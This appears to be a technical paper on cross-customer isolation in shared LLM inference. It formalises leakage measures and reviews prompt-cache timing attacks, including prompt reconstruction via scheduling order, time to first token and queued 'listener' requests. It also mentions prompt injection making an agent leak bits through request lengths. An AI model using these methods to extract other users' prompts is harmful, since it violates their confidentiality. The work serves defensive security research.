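Suppose A and B both use a published template as their system prompt, the standing instructions that open every conversation. If B's request reuses cache blocks left by A's request, A has influenced the timing of B's response and perhaps B's bill. The template is public, so B can already guess that other customers use it. A correct guess is not influence, because it does not depend on anything A did, but B can learn from the cache hit that somebody used the template recently.

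How much a cache hit on a public template reveals about customer A depends on who else uses the template. If a thousand customers send it every hour, it will be in the cache with or without A, so the hit reveals almost nothing about A. If A is the only other customer, and the template is for a clinic that treats addiction, the hit reveals something specific about A. A policy that permits sharing because a text is public therefore does not protect the confidential fact that a particular customer used it.

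A provider could avoid the problem by loading public templates itself and keeping them in the cache permanently. B would then get a cache hit whatever A did, so the hit would not reflect any influence from A.

#### Delay caused only by load

Suppose B waits longer because A has sent a long prompt. A test that removes A's request will detect this influence, but a test that replaces A's text with other text of the same length will not. Most shared services have to permit this influence, since hiding it would require reserving capacity for each customer. How well customers can detect such load is a separate empirical question.

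The permission is safe only if A's activity is not sensitive and does not encode anything sensitive. A law firm might not want a rival to notice a surge in its work the night before a merger. Prompt injection might also make A's agent leak data by sending long requests for a 1 and short ones for a 0, much as Lampson's service did. A policy that permits any effect of length would permit this too. Providers may also want to limit the delay, because otherwise A could shut B out.

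#### A colleague's useful note

Suppose an agent learns from one employee how to file an expense claim and uses the method for another. Removal and replacement both show influence, but the team set up the shared memory for this purpose. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit with four models in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. Sharing procedures between users, while keeping each user's preferences separate, raised the percentage of correct steps in a web navigation test by 2.35 to 4.10 points over agents that had only their own user's memory.

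Sharing users' preferences as well as procedures often hurt performance. In a coding test, Gemma 4-26B scored 56.2 out of 100 with its own user's memory and 57.6 with shared procedures. When it could also retrieve other users' preferences, labelled as hints without authority, the score fell to 50.1. The effect varied by model, and Qwen 3.6-27B did slightly better with everything shared than with its own user's memory alone.

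A sensible team policy would therefore permit shared procedures but forbid one person's preferences from governing another's work. Under that policy, the private meaning of "last year" counts as contamination, but the expense method does not. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) states the requirement in terms of scope, saying that a write to shared memory may keep or narrow the group to which information applies but must never silently widen it.

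Whether influence counts as contamination depends on permission rather than harm. A colleague's mistaken note about expenses may lead to a wrong claim, but this is an error within permitted sharing. A stranger's correct answer that reaches B through a faulty cache is contamination, even though B benefits.

#### An answer that may be invented

Suppose B's assistant produces a ten-digit account number that belongs to a real customer of the same bank. The number may have leaked from that customer's data, or the model may have made it up. If the bank has 10 million accounts, a random ten-digit number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching one of them, so a busy service will produce such matches regularly. A match counts as a leak only if the model would have been less likely to produce the number without that customer's data.

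Alpay and Alpay measure influence by running each test with and without the forbidden text and subtracting the rate without it from the rate with it. If a number appears in 3% of runs either way, there is no evidence of influence. They also plant markers that a model is very unlikely to invent, and record whether each marker is still visible to the model after the defence has processed the input.

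B cannot run this comparison because B does not control the stranger's requests. The provider can check its logs to see whether the stranger's data entered B's context, and can repeat the request without that data. If the data was never there, the model may have invented the number or memorised it in training. Memorisation could still be a privacy failure, but another customer's current request did not cause it. Tests that look for planted markers can also miss a leak, because a model may paraphrase a secret without repeating it.

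### Is exact noninterference worth defining?

One objection is that no useful shared machine can satisfy the definition. Lampson made the same point about total isolation, and Gray and Syverson concede that real systems are too complex to be both ideally secure and adequately functional. For inference, the difficulty is clear if the comparison removes A's request, because an engine that starts B's work as soon as A's finishes necessarily reveals something about A.

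The objection is much weaker when the comparison is narrower. Under Sun and Xiao's equal-length replacement and their assumptions about A's behaviour, giving each account its own salt removes the influence completely. A single engine could also, in principle, hide hits in a cache shared by all accounts, but this requires exact control over when replies are sent, and customers then get none of the benefit of sharing.

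Exact results also exist for agent software. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that every program in a small language for writing agents satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. A programmer can override the separation by explicitly marking untrusted data as trusted, so a reviewer can find each exception. The theorem does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. One such leak carries little information, but Garby and colleagues describe how a loop that retries failed runs could extract an entire secret one bit at a time, so the protection in practice depends on what the observer can see and how often.

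Gray and Syverson defend the ideal as a way to establish what is possible and as a step towards definitions that allow limited flow. The ideal also makes a list of channels unnecessary. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and a provider that blocks known leaks one by one cannot know how many remain. A requirement on B's whole view covers them all, because anything B infers from a delay, a bill or the wording of a reply comes from that view. Where zero influence is impractical, the same comparison still shows what a provider has to limit. Lampson ended his note with that less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and bound the capacity of the covert channels.

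## Isolation as a bounded quantity

Noninterference requires B's view to have the same distribution whatever A does. A service that slightly delays B's reply when A has sent a certain text fails this requirement, and so does a service that delivers A's whole prompt to B. A provider that cannot reach zero influence therefore needs to measure how much A's actions can change the distribution of B's view. It can then replace "no influence" with "influence at most ε", where ε is a number it can state, test and weigh against cost.

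### Total variation distance and advantage

Let P be the distribution of B's view in one world and Q its distribution in the other. The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where the sum runs over all possible views v. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no view can occur in both worlds.

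In the earlier example, B's reply arrived within 50 milliseconds in 90% of cases if A had sent a certain text, and in 10% of cases if A had not. The distance is the difference in the probability of the event "fast reply", 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The sum gives the same result, ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

The distance also measures how well B can guess. Suppose a fair coin decides whether A sends the text, and B guesses "yes" whenever some event E occurs. B is right with probability

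½P(E) + ½(1 − Q(E)) = ½(1 + P(E) − Q(E)).

The difference P(E) − Q(E) is the advantage of B's rule, which is the probability that B answers "yes" when the correct answer is yes, minus the probability that B answers "yes" when the correct answer is no. The best rule uses the event E with the largest difference, so its advantage equals the total variation distance between P and Q. If that distance is ε and the two cases are equally likely, B's best guess is right with probability (1 + ε)/2.

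Sun and Xiao measured advantages near both ends of the scale in one test, in which an observer tried to tell whether a 16-token text was in a shared cache. A rule based on the delay of the request containing the text had an advantage of 0.07, which means guessing right 53.5% of the time at even odds. A rule based on other requests queued behind that request had an advantage of 0.987, which means guessing right more than 99% of the time.

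A measured advantage comes from one decision rule, so it only gives a lower bound on the distance. If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. An upper bound on the distance is much stronger, because He and colleagues prove that processing a view cannot increase the distance between the two distributions. The bound therefore covers every rule B might apply, including ones nobody has thought of, and every part of the view B might examine.

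### When the odds are not even

Accuracy alone can mislead when one answer is much more likely than the other. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. If only 10% of records were, an attacker who always says "no" is right 90% of the time without learning anything. This rule's advantage is 0 because it gives the same answer whether or not the record was in the training data.

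They also prove that the total variation distance limits guessing at any odds and for any number of possible secrets. Let T be the largest distance between the views under any two secrets, and let m be the probability of the likeliest secret before the observer sees anything. A blind guess is wrong with probability 1 − m, and seeing the view can remove at most a fraction T of that error. The observer therefore guesses right with probability at most

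m + (1 − m)T.

If m = 0.9 and T = 0.07, the limit is 0.907, barely better than always giving the same answer.

A test with a high advantage can still return many false positives when few of the texts tried are in the cache. Suppose an observer's test has an advantage of 0.98, with an error rate of 1% in each world, and the observer tries 10,000 texts, of which 100 are in the cache. The test returns "yes" for 99 of the cached texts and 99 of the 9,900 others, so half of its positive answers are wrong. The risk to A therefore depends on how much the observer already suspects, as well as on the service.

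### Leakage in bits

Information theory measures the same influence in bits. The entropy of a secret X, H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), expresses how uncertain an observer is about it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random 64-bit key has 64. The mutual information between the secret and the observer's view Y is the average fall in uncertainty,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

which is 0 exactly when the view is independent of the secret. Its value depends on how likely each secret is. If nobody knows those probabilities, an analyst can use the channel capacity, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of probabilities gives.

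*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows that this average can be a very poor measure of the risk that someone guesses a secret in one try. Smith compares two programs that leak a secret. If the secret is a random 64-bit key, one program reveals the whole key when it is divisible by 8 and otherwise reveals only that it is not. The other always reveals the last nine bits.

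| | Reveals the whole key one time in eight | Always reveals nine bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.2 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the key in one try | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

Mutual information ranks the nine-bit program as slightly worse, although it leaves the key practically impossible to guess. Smith therefore proposes to start from the guess itself. Let V be the probability that an observer's best single guess is right. The min-entropy leakage is

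log₂(V with the view / V without it).

The chance of guessing a 64-bit key blindly is 2⁻⁶⁴. A program that raises it to about 2⁻³ leaks about 61 bits by this measure. For a yes-or-no secret at even odds, an advantage of ε raises V from ½ to (1 + ε)/2, so the leakage is log₂(1 + ε) bits and depends only on the advantage.

Smith points out that min-entropy leakage also has a limitation, because two queries with equal leakage can reveal very different amounts when repeated. Checking one password and asking whether a secret number lies below some value both leak 1 bit. But 20 well-chosen comparisons can distinguish about a million possibilities, while 20 password checks can distinguish only 21. A probe for one complete text in a cache resembles a password check. If the observer can test a text piece by piece, each answer narrows the search and the total leakage grows much faster.

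### Differential privacy and Rényi divergence

Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect individual records in a database, limits the ratio between two probabilities. Applied to B's view, it requires that for any two inputs x and x′ under comparison and every event E,

Pr[V_B(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^γ · Pr[V_B(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

In the literature, γ is written as ε, but here ε already stands for the advantage. If δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure", and no event can be more than e^γ times as likely in one world as in the other.

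*Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (Ghazi and Issa, 2023) connects the two measures. Limiting the total variation distance to η is the same as requiring differential privacy with γ = 0 and δ = η. Pure differential privacy caps the distance at (e^γ − 1)/(e^γ + 1), which is 0.46 for γ = 1. The distance can be lower in a particular system. For example, adding Laplace noise, a standard way to reach γ = 1, gives a distance of 0.39.

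The main weakness of total variation as a guarantee is that a small distance does not imply a finite γ in the pure sense. Barber and Duchi (2014), in *Privacy and Statistical Risk*, consider weakening differential privacy to a limit on total variation and warn that the result may not be fully satisfactory. Suppose a routing fault sends A's entire prompt to B in 1% of cases, and B sees nothing of A otherwise. The distance is only 0.01, but A would hardly accept this. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, call this a catastrophic failure, meaning that some test sometimes succeeds and never gives a false alarm. They point out that no guarantee with δ above 0 rules it out by itself.

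Pure differential privacy rules it out. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues note that it often reduces performance a lot, and that nobody can reliably estimate γ by sampling a system from outside, because the worst event may be too rare to appear in the samples. They give methods that use samples to estimate the total variation distance instead. Some common kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, also do not satisfy pure differential privacy. Extreme values of Gaussian noise are very unlikely in both worlds, but the ratio of their probabilities has no limit.

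Rényi divergence lies between an average and a worst case. For an order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σᵥ P(v)^α Q(v)^(1−α).

Near α = 1, the Rényi divergence D_α averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which pure differential privacy limits. Zero-concentrated differential privacy covers all orders together by requiring D_α ≤ ρα for every α above 1. The US Census Bureau used it to protect the 2020 census.

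Converting a privacy guarantee from one measure to another can make it look much weaker than it is. For example, the Census Bureau reported its protection for one set of data as γ = 19.61 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Those values alone would allow an attacker with a false alarm rate of 1% to detect a difference in nearly every case. Terada and colleagues analyzed the original guarantee and found that, at the same false alarm rate, it is as strong as pure differential privacy with γ = 4.25, which limits detection to about 70% of cases. A provider that publishes a single privacy parameter could mislead its customers in the same way, so it should also state how often an observer could guess right.

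*The Stateful Isolation Law*, which Fields (2026) published independently, proposes a single measure of contamination for all AI inference, based on Rényi divergence. It compares the distribution of A's output given both customers' inputs with the distribution given only A's, and sets a limit on the divergence for each of several compliance tiers. This is the two-world comparison with an adjustable α. But the formula holds the system's state fixed on both sides, so it leaves out whatever B's earlier requests have already put into the cache. Fields provides the proofs and thresholds only to paying licensees, so outsiders cannot check the theorems. Some of the published arithmetic is also wrong. The KV cache of one long session is given as about 16 GB, although the listed factors multiply to 344 GB. A cache hit-or-miss signal is given as carrying about 16.8 bits per token, although a signal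 with two values can carry at most 1 bit per observation. The framework therefore supports no factual claim about how much real services leak or which limits would be safe.

### One case in several measures

Suppose A's secret is a yes or no, each equally likely, and B gets one observation. The table compares three services. The first gives B a weak clue every time, the second reveals the answer outright in 7% of cases and otherwise gives no clue, and the third gives a strong clue every time. In the first and third, the clue is equally likely to be wrong whether the answer is yes or no.

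| | Faint clue | Rare disclosure | Strong clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Best guess is right | 53.5% | 53.5% | 99% |
| Mutual information | 0.0035 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.098 bits | 0.098 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Smallest γ with δ = 0 | 0.14 | none | 4.6 |

With equal error rates, a guess is wrong with probability q = (1 − ε)/2, and the mutual information is

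1 − q log₂(1/q) − (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)).

The result is 0.0035 bits for ε = 0.07 (q = 0.465) and 0.92 bits for ε = 0.98 (q = 0.01). The strong clue has 14 times the advantage of the faint clue but carries about 260 times as many bits.

For small advantages, this formula gives roughly 0.72ε² bits, so the number of bits shrinks much faster than the advantage does. Even a leak of 0.01 bits per observation is compatible with an advantage of almost 0.12, which would let B guess right 56% of the time.

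The faint clue and the rare disclosure have the same advantage because B's best guess is right equally often with either. But B is never very confident after a faint clue, and is certain after a disclosure. Mutual information is 20 times higher for the rare disclosure, and no finite γ describes the disclosure.

Advantage is still the most useful of these measures for shared inference. Many questions that one customer might ask about another have yes-or-no answers, testers can measure the advantage of a given attack, and the result translates directly into a chance of guessing right. However, a provider that promises a small advantage should separately promise never to deliver one customer's data to another, because a limit on advantage permits such leaks if they are rare.

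### Limits on bits over a long run

Some defences limit the total number of bits that a system leaks over a long period. Predictive mitigation, an older defence against timing leaks, limits the total over a whole run by releasing results on a predicted schedule and slowing the schedule after each wrong prediction. Sun and Xiao object that such a limit does not show how safe any single bit is.

Suppose a provider guarantees that at most 10 bits leak in a day of a million requests, an average of 0.00001 bits per request. A law firm wants to hide whether it has sent a certain merger agreement to the service. That secret contains at most 1 bit of information, so the first reply could reveal it completely without breaking the guarantee.

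Even a limit below 1 bit can protect such a secret poorly. With a limit of half a bit per day, an observer who starts at even odds may still guess right 89% of the time. Keeping the observer's advantage below 0.1 would require a daily limit of about 0.007 bits.

A limit on total bits is more useful for long secrets, although Smith's objection applies there too. A service that leaks 10 bits on average could reveal a random 128-bit key in full to about 8% of observers and nothing to the others.

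Yan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Mirage* that a single timing measurement reveals at most a few bits, so anyone reconstructing a long private text has to try many different continuations of it. Their cache defence counts these attempts and starts to disguise cache hits once the count exceeds a budget. They do not claim to hide everything in the attempts before that point, and a single early attempt may be enough for an observer who only wants to know whether a particular text is in the cache. For such secrets, Sun and Xiao show that the observer's advantage under predictive mitigation cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of a wrong prediction when the text is cached and when it is not.

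### A definition for shared inference

A number such as ε = 0.01 means little until a provider specifies who is watching, for how long, and which worlds it has compared. *Where the Savings Go* fixes these choices in one definition. A service is (β, ε)-secure if

TV(O's view in W, O's view in Wᵃ) ≤ ε

for every workload W, every account a in it that meets certain conditions, and every set O of other accounts that stays within a rate budget β. Wᵃ is the same workload after random text of equal length has replaced everything that account a shares with other accounts. With ε = 0, the definition becomes noninterference for this comparison.

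The observer O may be one account or several under common control. Its view is the joint record of all its requests. Sun and Xiao make no assumption about whether the provider can tell that the accounts belong together. A defence that hides a cache hit only from the account that caused it may fail, because O can watch from another account.

**The rate budget.** Most small leaks grow with repetition. Ghazi and Issa show that k observations with an advantage of ε each can reach 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ in the worst case, so 100 observations at 0.07 could bring an observer close to certainty. A meaningful limit on the advantage needs a limit on the number of requests. In any period of t seconds, the observers together may send at most

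b + rt requests,

where b allows for a burst and r is a steady rate. With b = 60 and r = 2, for example, they can send 120 requests in 30 seconds. A similar formula limits their input tokens, and a third limit applies to the number of requests in progress at once. The budget covers the sum over all the observer's accounts. If somebody can cheaply open enough accounts to exceed β, the guarantee no longer applies, so a provider has to choose β with that in mind.

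The definition applies only if the observer is not using the victim's own account and the victim meets the conditions of Sun and Xiao's replacement test, which requires fixed reply lengths and later requests that do not depend on what the replies contain. Many real customers do not meet these conditions, so the definition does not cover them. An AI agent, for example, usually reads a reply to decide what to do next, so the reply's content affects the size and timing of its later requests.

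The limit ε on an observer's advantage has to hold for every workload, including one in which the service is otherwise idle. A workload consists of all the accounts active during one cache epoch, with their programs, their texts and the initial state of the cache. An epoch lasts until nothing sent during it can still be in the cache, which may take from a few minutes to a day. Suppose an observer's advantage is 0.98 during one quiet hour each night and 0.02 during the other 23 hours. The average over the day is 0.06, but the observer can wait for the quiet hour, so the service is not secure for any ε below 0.98.

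The provider may use any mechanism to admit, schedule, cache, route and release requests. It may use randomness, read all content and know who sent each request, as long as it does not need to know the future. The definition applies to any account within the budget, including those of ordinary customers, so it also limits what customers can gain from texts that others have cached, as Sun and Xiao prove.

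If a service has ε = 0.01, an observer who starts at even odds has at most a 50.5% chance of guessing right, however the observer arranges the requests within one epoch. If A sends the same secret again in later epochs, the observer gets further chances that the single-epoch limit does not cover.

Sun and Xiao also define a one-shot advantage, where only one of the victim's shared texts differs between the two worlds. This corresponds to asking whether a particular text was cached, which their experiments test. The experiments can prove that a service is insecure for a given ε, but proving that it is secure requires an argument that covers all workloads and all observers.

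### From one cached text to a guess among many

An observer may want to know which of several texts was in the cache. Suppose a clinic's assistant sends the same form for every patient, and only the name of the condition varies, among four possibilities. An observer who knows the form wants to know which condition a particular patient has. Sun and Xiao's Proposition 1 shows how a limit on how well the observer can tell whether one text was in the cache also limits how well they can guess among several.

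The proposition concerns candidate texts that are identical except in at most d segments. The segments have to be in the same positions and line up with the cache's blocks. If the one-shot advantage is at most ε for each segment, the observer's views under any two candidates are at most

T = 2dε

apart in total variation. If the service is (β, ε)-secure, T is 2ε for any number of segments, because the definition already allows all the shared texts to change at once.

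The factor of 2 arises because the proof changes each segment in two steps. To change "asthma" to "diabetes", it first replaces "asthma" with random tokens that nobody else has sent, then replaces those tokens with "diabetes". Each replacement changes the distribution of the view by at most ε. Changing d segments takes at most 2d replacements, so it changes the distribution by at most 2dε.

The general limit on guessing then applies. If m is the probability of the likeliest candidate, the observer guesses right with probability at most m + (1 − m)T. For four equally likely conditions, m is 0.25:

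| One-shot advantage ε | Segments that differ | T | Best guess is right in at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 26.5% |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.14 | 35.5% |
| 0.07 | 3 | 0.42 | 56.5% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The limit weakens quickly as the candidates differ in more segments. With five differing segments, keeping T at or below 0.1 requires a one-shot advantage of at most 0.01. Once 2dε reaches 1, the proposition gives no protection.

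The proof also requires that the service respond to content only through cache lookups. It compares two worlds with the same random choices. As long as every lookup gives the same result in both, the service schedules the same work and other customers see the same replies, so their views can diverge only after a lookup that hits in one world and misses in the other. This argument fails if the service uses a content filter, which may react to a word that no cache lookup involves. It also fails with a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer to a new question with a similar meaning, and with routing by a hash of the prompt's opening tokens, which OpenAI uses.

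The candidates must also have the same number of tokens. If "asthma" and "diabetes" differed in token count, the observer might tell them apart by load alone, which this comparison is meant to exclude.

Under the proposition, a low advantage on the question about one text limits the success of any guess among such candidates, but a high advantage does not mean that an observer can recover an unknown prompt. Recovery would also require the observer to come up with the right candidate and the victim's text to stay in the cache through many attempts.

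## How much a shared prompt cache reveals through timing

If customer B sends a long document that customer A sent a minute earlier, a shared cache lets the engine skip most of the prefill and return B's first token sooner. If B knows how long an uncached document of that length usually takes, the fast reply is evidence that somebody else has recently sent this one.

A cache hit saves more time when the cached text is longer. Sun and Xiao measured this with an 8-billion-parameter model on an L40S card, where a hit saved about 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096. At that rate, a 16-token block saves roughly a millisecond, which ordinary network and queueing delays can easily hide.

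Timing is often unnecessary for detecting a cache hit, because many providers report how many input tokens came from the cache. These counts can reveal hits that timing would not. When Fahey tested Groq from a single account, the counts confirmed reuse even though replies that used the cache were slower on average (0.766 seconds versus 0.460). Sun and colleagues relied mainly on these counts in their tests of relays.

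### Known texts and unknown prompts

The easier task for an observer is to learn whether a text they already have is in the cache. According to Sun and colleagues, a hit might confirm that a confidential template is in active use, that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine, or that somebody is working on a particular document. A hit doesn't identify which of the customers sharing the cache used the text, and the test works only while the entry remains in the cache.

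Providers usually cache a prompt only above a minimum length, so a short private message on its own leaves no cache entry to detect. This protects agents much less, because the private part of their requests comes after long public instructions and tool descriptions that anyone can reproduce. Sun and colleagues examined 17 of these public openings from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all exceeded 1,024 tokens.

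Reconstructing an unknown prompt is harder, though prefix matching helps. Suppose ten tokens are unknown and the model's vocabulary has 100,000. Guessing all ten at once could take 10⁵⁰ attempts. If the cache shows whether each next token is right, at most 10 × 100,000 = 1 million attempts are needed, and a language model that ranks likely continuations reduces the number much further. For this to work, Sun and colleagues find that several conditions must hold together:

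- The signal distinguishes between competing continuations. A cache that stores only full 16-token blocks gives no credit for one correct token.
- The observer can tell the victim's entry from entries that the observer's own guesses have created.
- Guesses keep reaching the machine that holds the victim's entry, and the entry survives until the last guess.
- The true continuation is among the candidates.
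- The observer can afford all the requests and stay within the rate limits.

On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues met these conditions and recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. The text was one of about 65,000 possibilities (16 bits), far fewer than for an ordinary paragraph.

### The first attacks

The early attacks aimed to reconstruct other users' prompts. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented PromptPeek, which uses the order of replies instead of their delay. At the time, SGLang by default served waiting requests with the longest cached prefix first, so a correct guess was answered before the wrong ones. With a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 card, PromptPeek succeeded in 95% of cases without background knowledge, and with a known template it recovered at least part of the user's input in 99%. The attack depends on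 that scheduling rule and has to finish before the GPU's memory fills up and the engine discards the victim's cache entry.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used the time to first token to classify single tokens as cached or not, with 99% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.003. They recovered system prompts with 89% accuracy at about 111 queries per token. False positives still accumulate over many guesses, so the probability that at least one of 100 wrong candidates looks cached is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 26%. Repeating the measurement can reduce these errors, but the first attempt puts the guess into the cache, so Song and colleagues had to clear their own entries between measurements.

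An attacker who knows a prompt's template has less to guess. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator of likely inputs on public data and tested it on a medical assistant with a fixed template. The attack recovered the exact disease in 62% of cases but the exact symptom description in only 13.5%, since people can describe symptoms in many more ways.

These results came mostly from engines the researchers ran themselves. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tried to extract prompts from commercial services and failed because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. They do not rule out extraction, but a single wrong token ends the search because no later token can match the cache.

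### An audit of 17 commercial services

Gu and colleagues had more success determining whether services shared caches between customers at all. In September and early October 2024, they tested 17 providers using their own accounts, so no real customer's text was involved.

To attempt a hit, one account sent a random sequence of 5,000 letters, and a second account then sent a prompt that began with the same 4,750. To produce a miss, an account sent a new random sequence. The researchers collected 250 response times of each kind in random order. If nothing that the first account sends can affect the second account's waiting time, both sets come from the same distribution. The audit tests this hypothesis with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

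D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)],

where F(t) is the share of replies that arrived within time t. D is also the advantage, within the sample, of the best rule of the form "answer 'cached' if the reply arrives within t".

Gu and colleagues reported sharing only if the p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, was below 10⁻⁸, with stricter limits where they ran several tests. With 250 timings of each kind, the p-value is roughly exp(−250D²), so D must reach about 0.27. This threshold makes false alarms extremely unlikely, but a service that leaks with an advantage of 0.2 would usually go undetected. DeepSeek's usage counts, for example, showed cache hits within a single account, but its response times showed no significant difference.

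The audit found caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven shared the cache across unrelated users: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI this applied to an embedding model, which turns text into numerical vectors. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as their documentation stated. At most providers, one request from the first account was enough to reveal sharing. The embedding models at OpenAI and Azure required 25, perhaps because requests went to several servers with separate caches.

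The timing of a single reply was less conclusive than the timings of 250. When the researchers classified individual times as cache hits or misses, average precision was mostly around 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Average precision fell towards chance for prompts well below 1,000 tokens.

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared. Fireworks had shared its cache across all users in 2024, but Fahey found no sign of such sharing in direct tests a year later.

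OpenAI and Anthropic now separate caches by organisation or workspace, and Fireworks and vLLM cite timing attacks in their documentation as a reason for separation. The figure of seven in 17 therefore describes the autumn of 2024. Today the timing signal matters mainly where strangers share an account, as behind many relays, and on privately run engines whose operators have not set cache salts.

### How one hit speeds up a whole queue

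Early timing attacks relied on how long the reply to the guess itself took. Sun and Xiao instead tracked how the time saved by a cache hit affects later requests. If an engine works in steps, takes requests in order of arrival and never idles while work is waiting, every request behind the hit finishes earlier by the full time saved.

In a simplified queue, let each step process four units of work. An observer sends a probe, which is a request containing the text in question, followed by three requests called listeners that have nothing to do with the text. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the amounts of work in order of arrival, request j finishes in step

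⌈(w₁ + … + wⱼ) / 4⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The probe takes two units of work if the text is new and one if it is in the cache.

| Request | Work | Finishes in step, text not cached | Finishes in step, text cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First listener | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second listener | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Third listener | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The probe finishes in step 1 whether it hits or misses the cache, so the timing of its own reply reveals almost nothing. On a hit, though, every listener finishes a whole step sooner. The hit saves only a quarter of a step's work, but without that saving, step 1 has one unit too many, which delays some work into each later step.

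Sun and Xiao measured both effects on an otherwise idle vLLM engine. With a 1,024-token hit, all 16 listeners behind the probe finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. With a 16-token hit and a queue arranged as in the table, seven of eight listeners finished 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier, about the length of a full step, and the eighth finished about 30 milliseconds earlier. This is why the advantage given earlier for a 16-token text was 0.07 from the probe's own delay but 0.987 from the listeners. Listeners also finished earlier on SGLang, which currently serves requests in order of arrival by default. Replies already in progress sped up too.

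Absolute delays are unreliable on a busy engine, so the observer counts steps instead. Requests that complete their prefill in the same step receive their first tokens together, so the observer can tell when each step ended from the arrival times of its own replies. It can then infer how much work the probe required by comparing short requests sent before and after the probe.

The main source of error in this reading is another customer's request that arrives in the short window around the probe and adds work. If such requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, a window of w seconds stays clear with probability e^(−λw). At 2.27 requests per second and a window of 0.1 seconds, this is about 80%. If every interruption spoiled the reading and nothing else went wrong, the advantage would still be about 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. In practice, most interruptions did not cause a misreading. The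 rule misread 24 of the 44 whose length could confuse the count, and 3 of the other 180.

### Where the reading works and where it fails

Sun and Xiao imitated other customers by replaying a 2023 record of conversations from Microsoft's Azure service. A single probe with its listeners distinguished cached from uncached texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98 on one L40S card at up to half of the engine's capacity. An earlier version of the test, in which the last step was sometimes only partly full, achieved advantages of only 0.50 to 0.94 on 256-token texts. After correcting the design, they repeated the experiment with every setting fixed in advance and got the same result.

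Results in other set-ups varied more:

| Set-up | Text, in tokens | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One L40S | 1,024 | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Two L40S, routed to the cached text | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four L40S, routed to the cached text | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four L40S, routed to the cached text | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Four L40S, routed in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
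| Two RTX PRO 6000, routed to the cached text | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| One H100 | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

At a load of three quarters of capacity, the observer's advantage on a single L40S fell to between 0.66 and 0.98. The engine was short of memory and, in the worst case, had already overwritten the victim's blocks in about 30% of trials. The same shortage explains the low figure for the 70-billion-parameter model, where the observer's own requests helped push the victim's text out of the cache. Once the text was gone, the observer had no hit to detect, so a provider that guaranteed longer retention would remove this obstacle. Above nine tenths of capacity, the combined traffic overloaded the engine.

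The more tokens a step can hold, the longer a text must be to show up in the count. A text of 1,024 tokens fills half a step on the L40S, where a step holds 2,048 tokens, but an eighth of a step on the larger RTX PRO 6000 and H100 cards, where the default is 8,192. On the RTX PRO 6000, texts of this length gave an advantage of only 0.14 to 0.45.

When a service runs several copies of the engine, many routers send each request to the copy that already holds the longest matching prefix, so an observer's probe reaches the copy that holds the victim's text. If the router ignores the cache and uses each copy in turn, a single probe usually reaches a copy without that text. However, honest customers then miss the cache just as often, and an observer who probed every copy regained an advantage of 0.34 to 0.84.

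Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, where an outsider would not initially know the step size, routing or retention. An outsider can, however, estimate the step size from their own requests when the engine is idle. Sun and Xiao also tested only whether a given text was in the cache, and their theorem for busy engines does not cover reconstructing cached text.

Even the answer to this limited question can reveal something private. In one test, a victim asked questions of an assistant that looked up passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. The observer knew when the victim asked and tried to identify which of four passages the assistant had retrieved first. The observer was right 97% of the time on an idle engine and 85% at half capacity, against 25% by chance. The articles were public, but the choice of passage depended on the victim's question.

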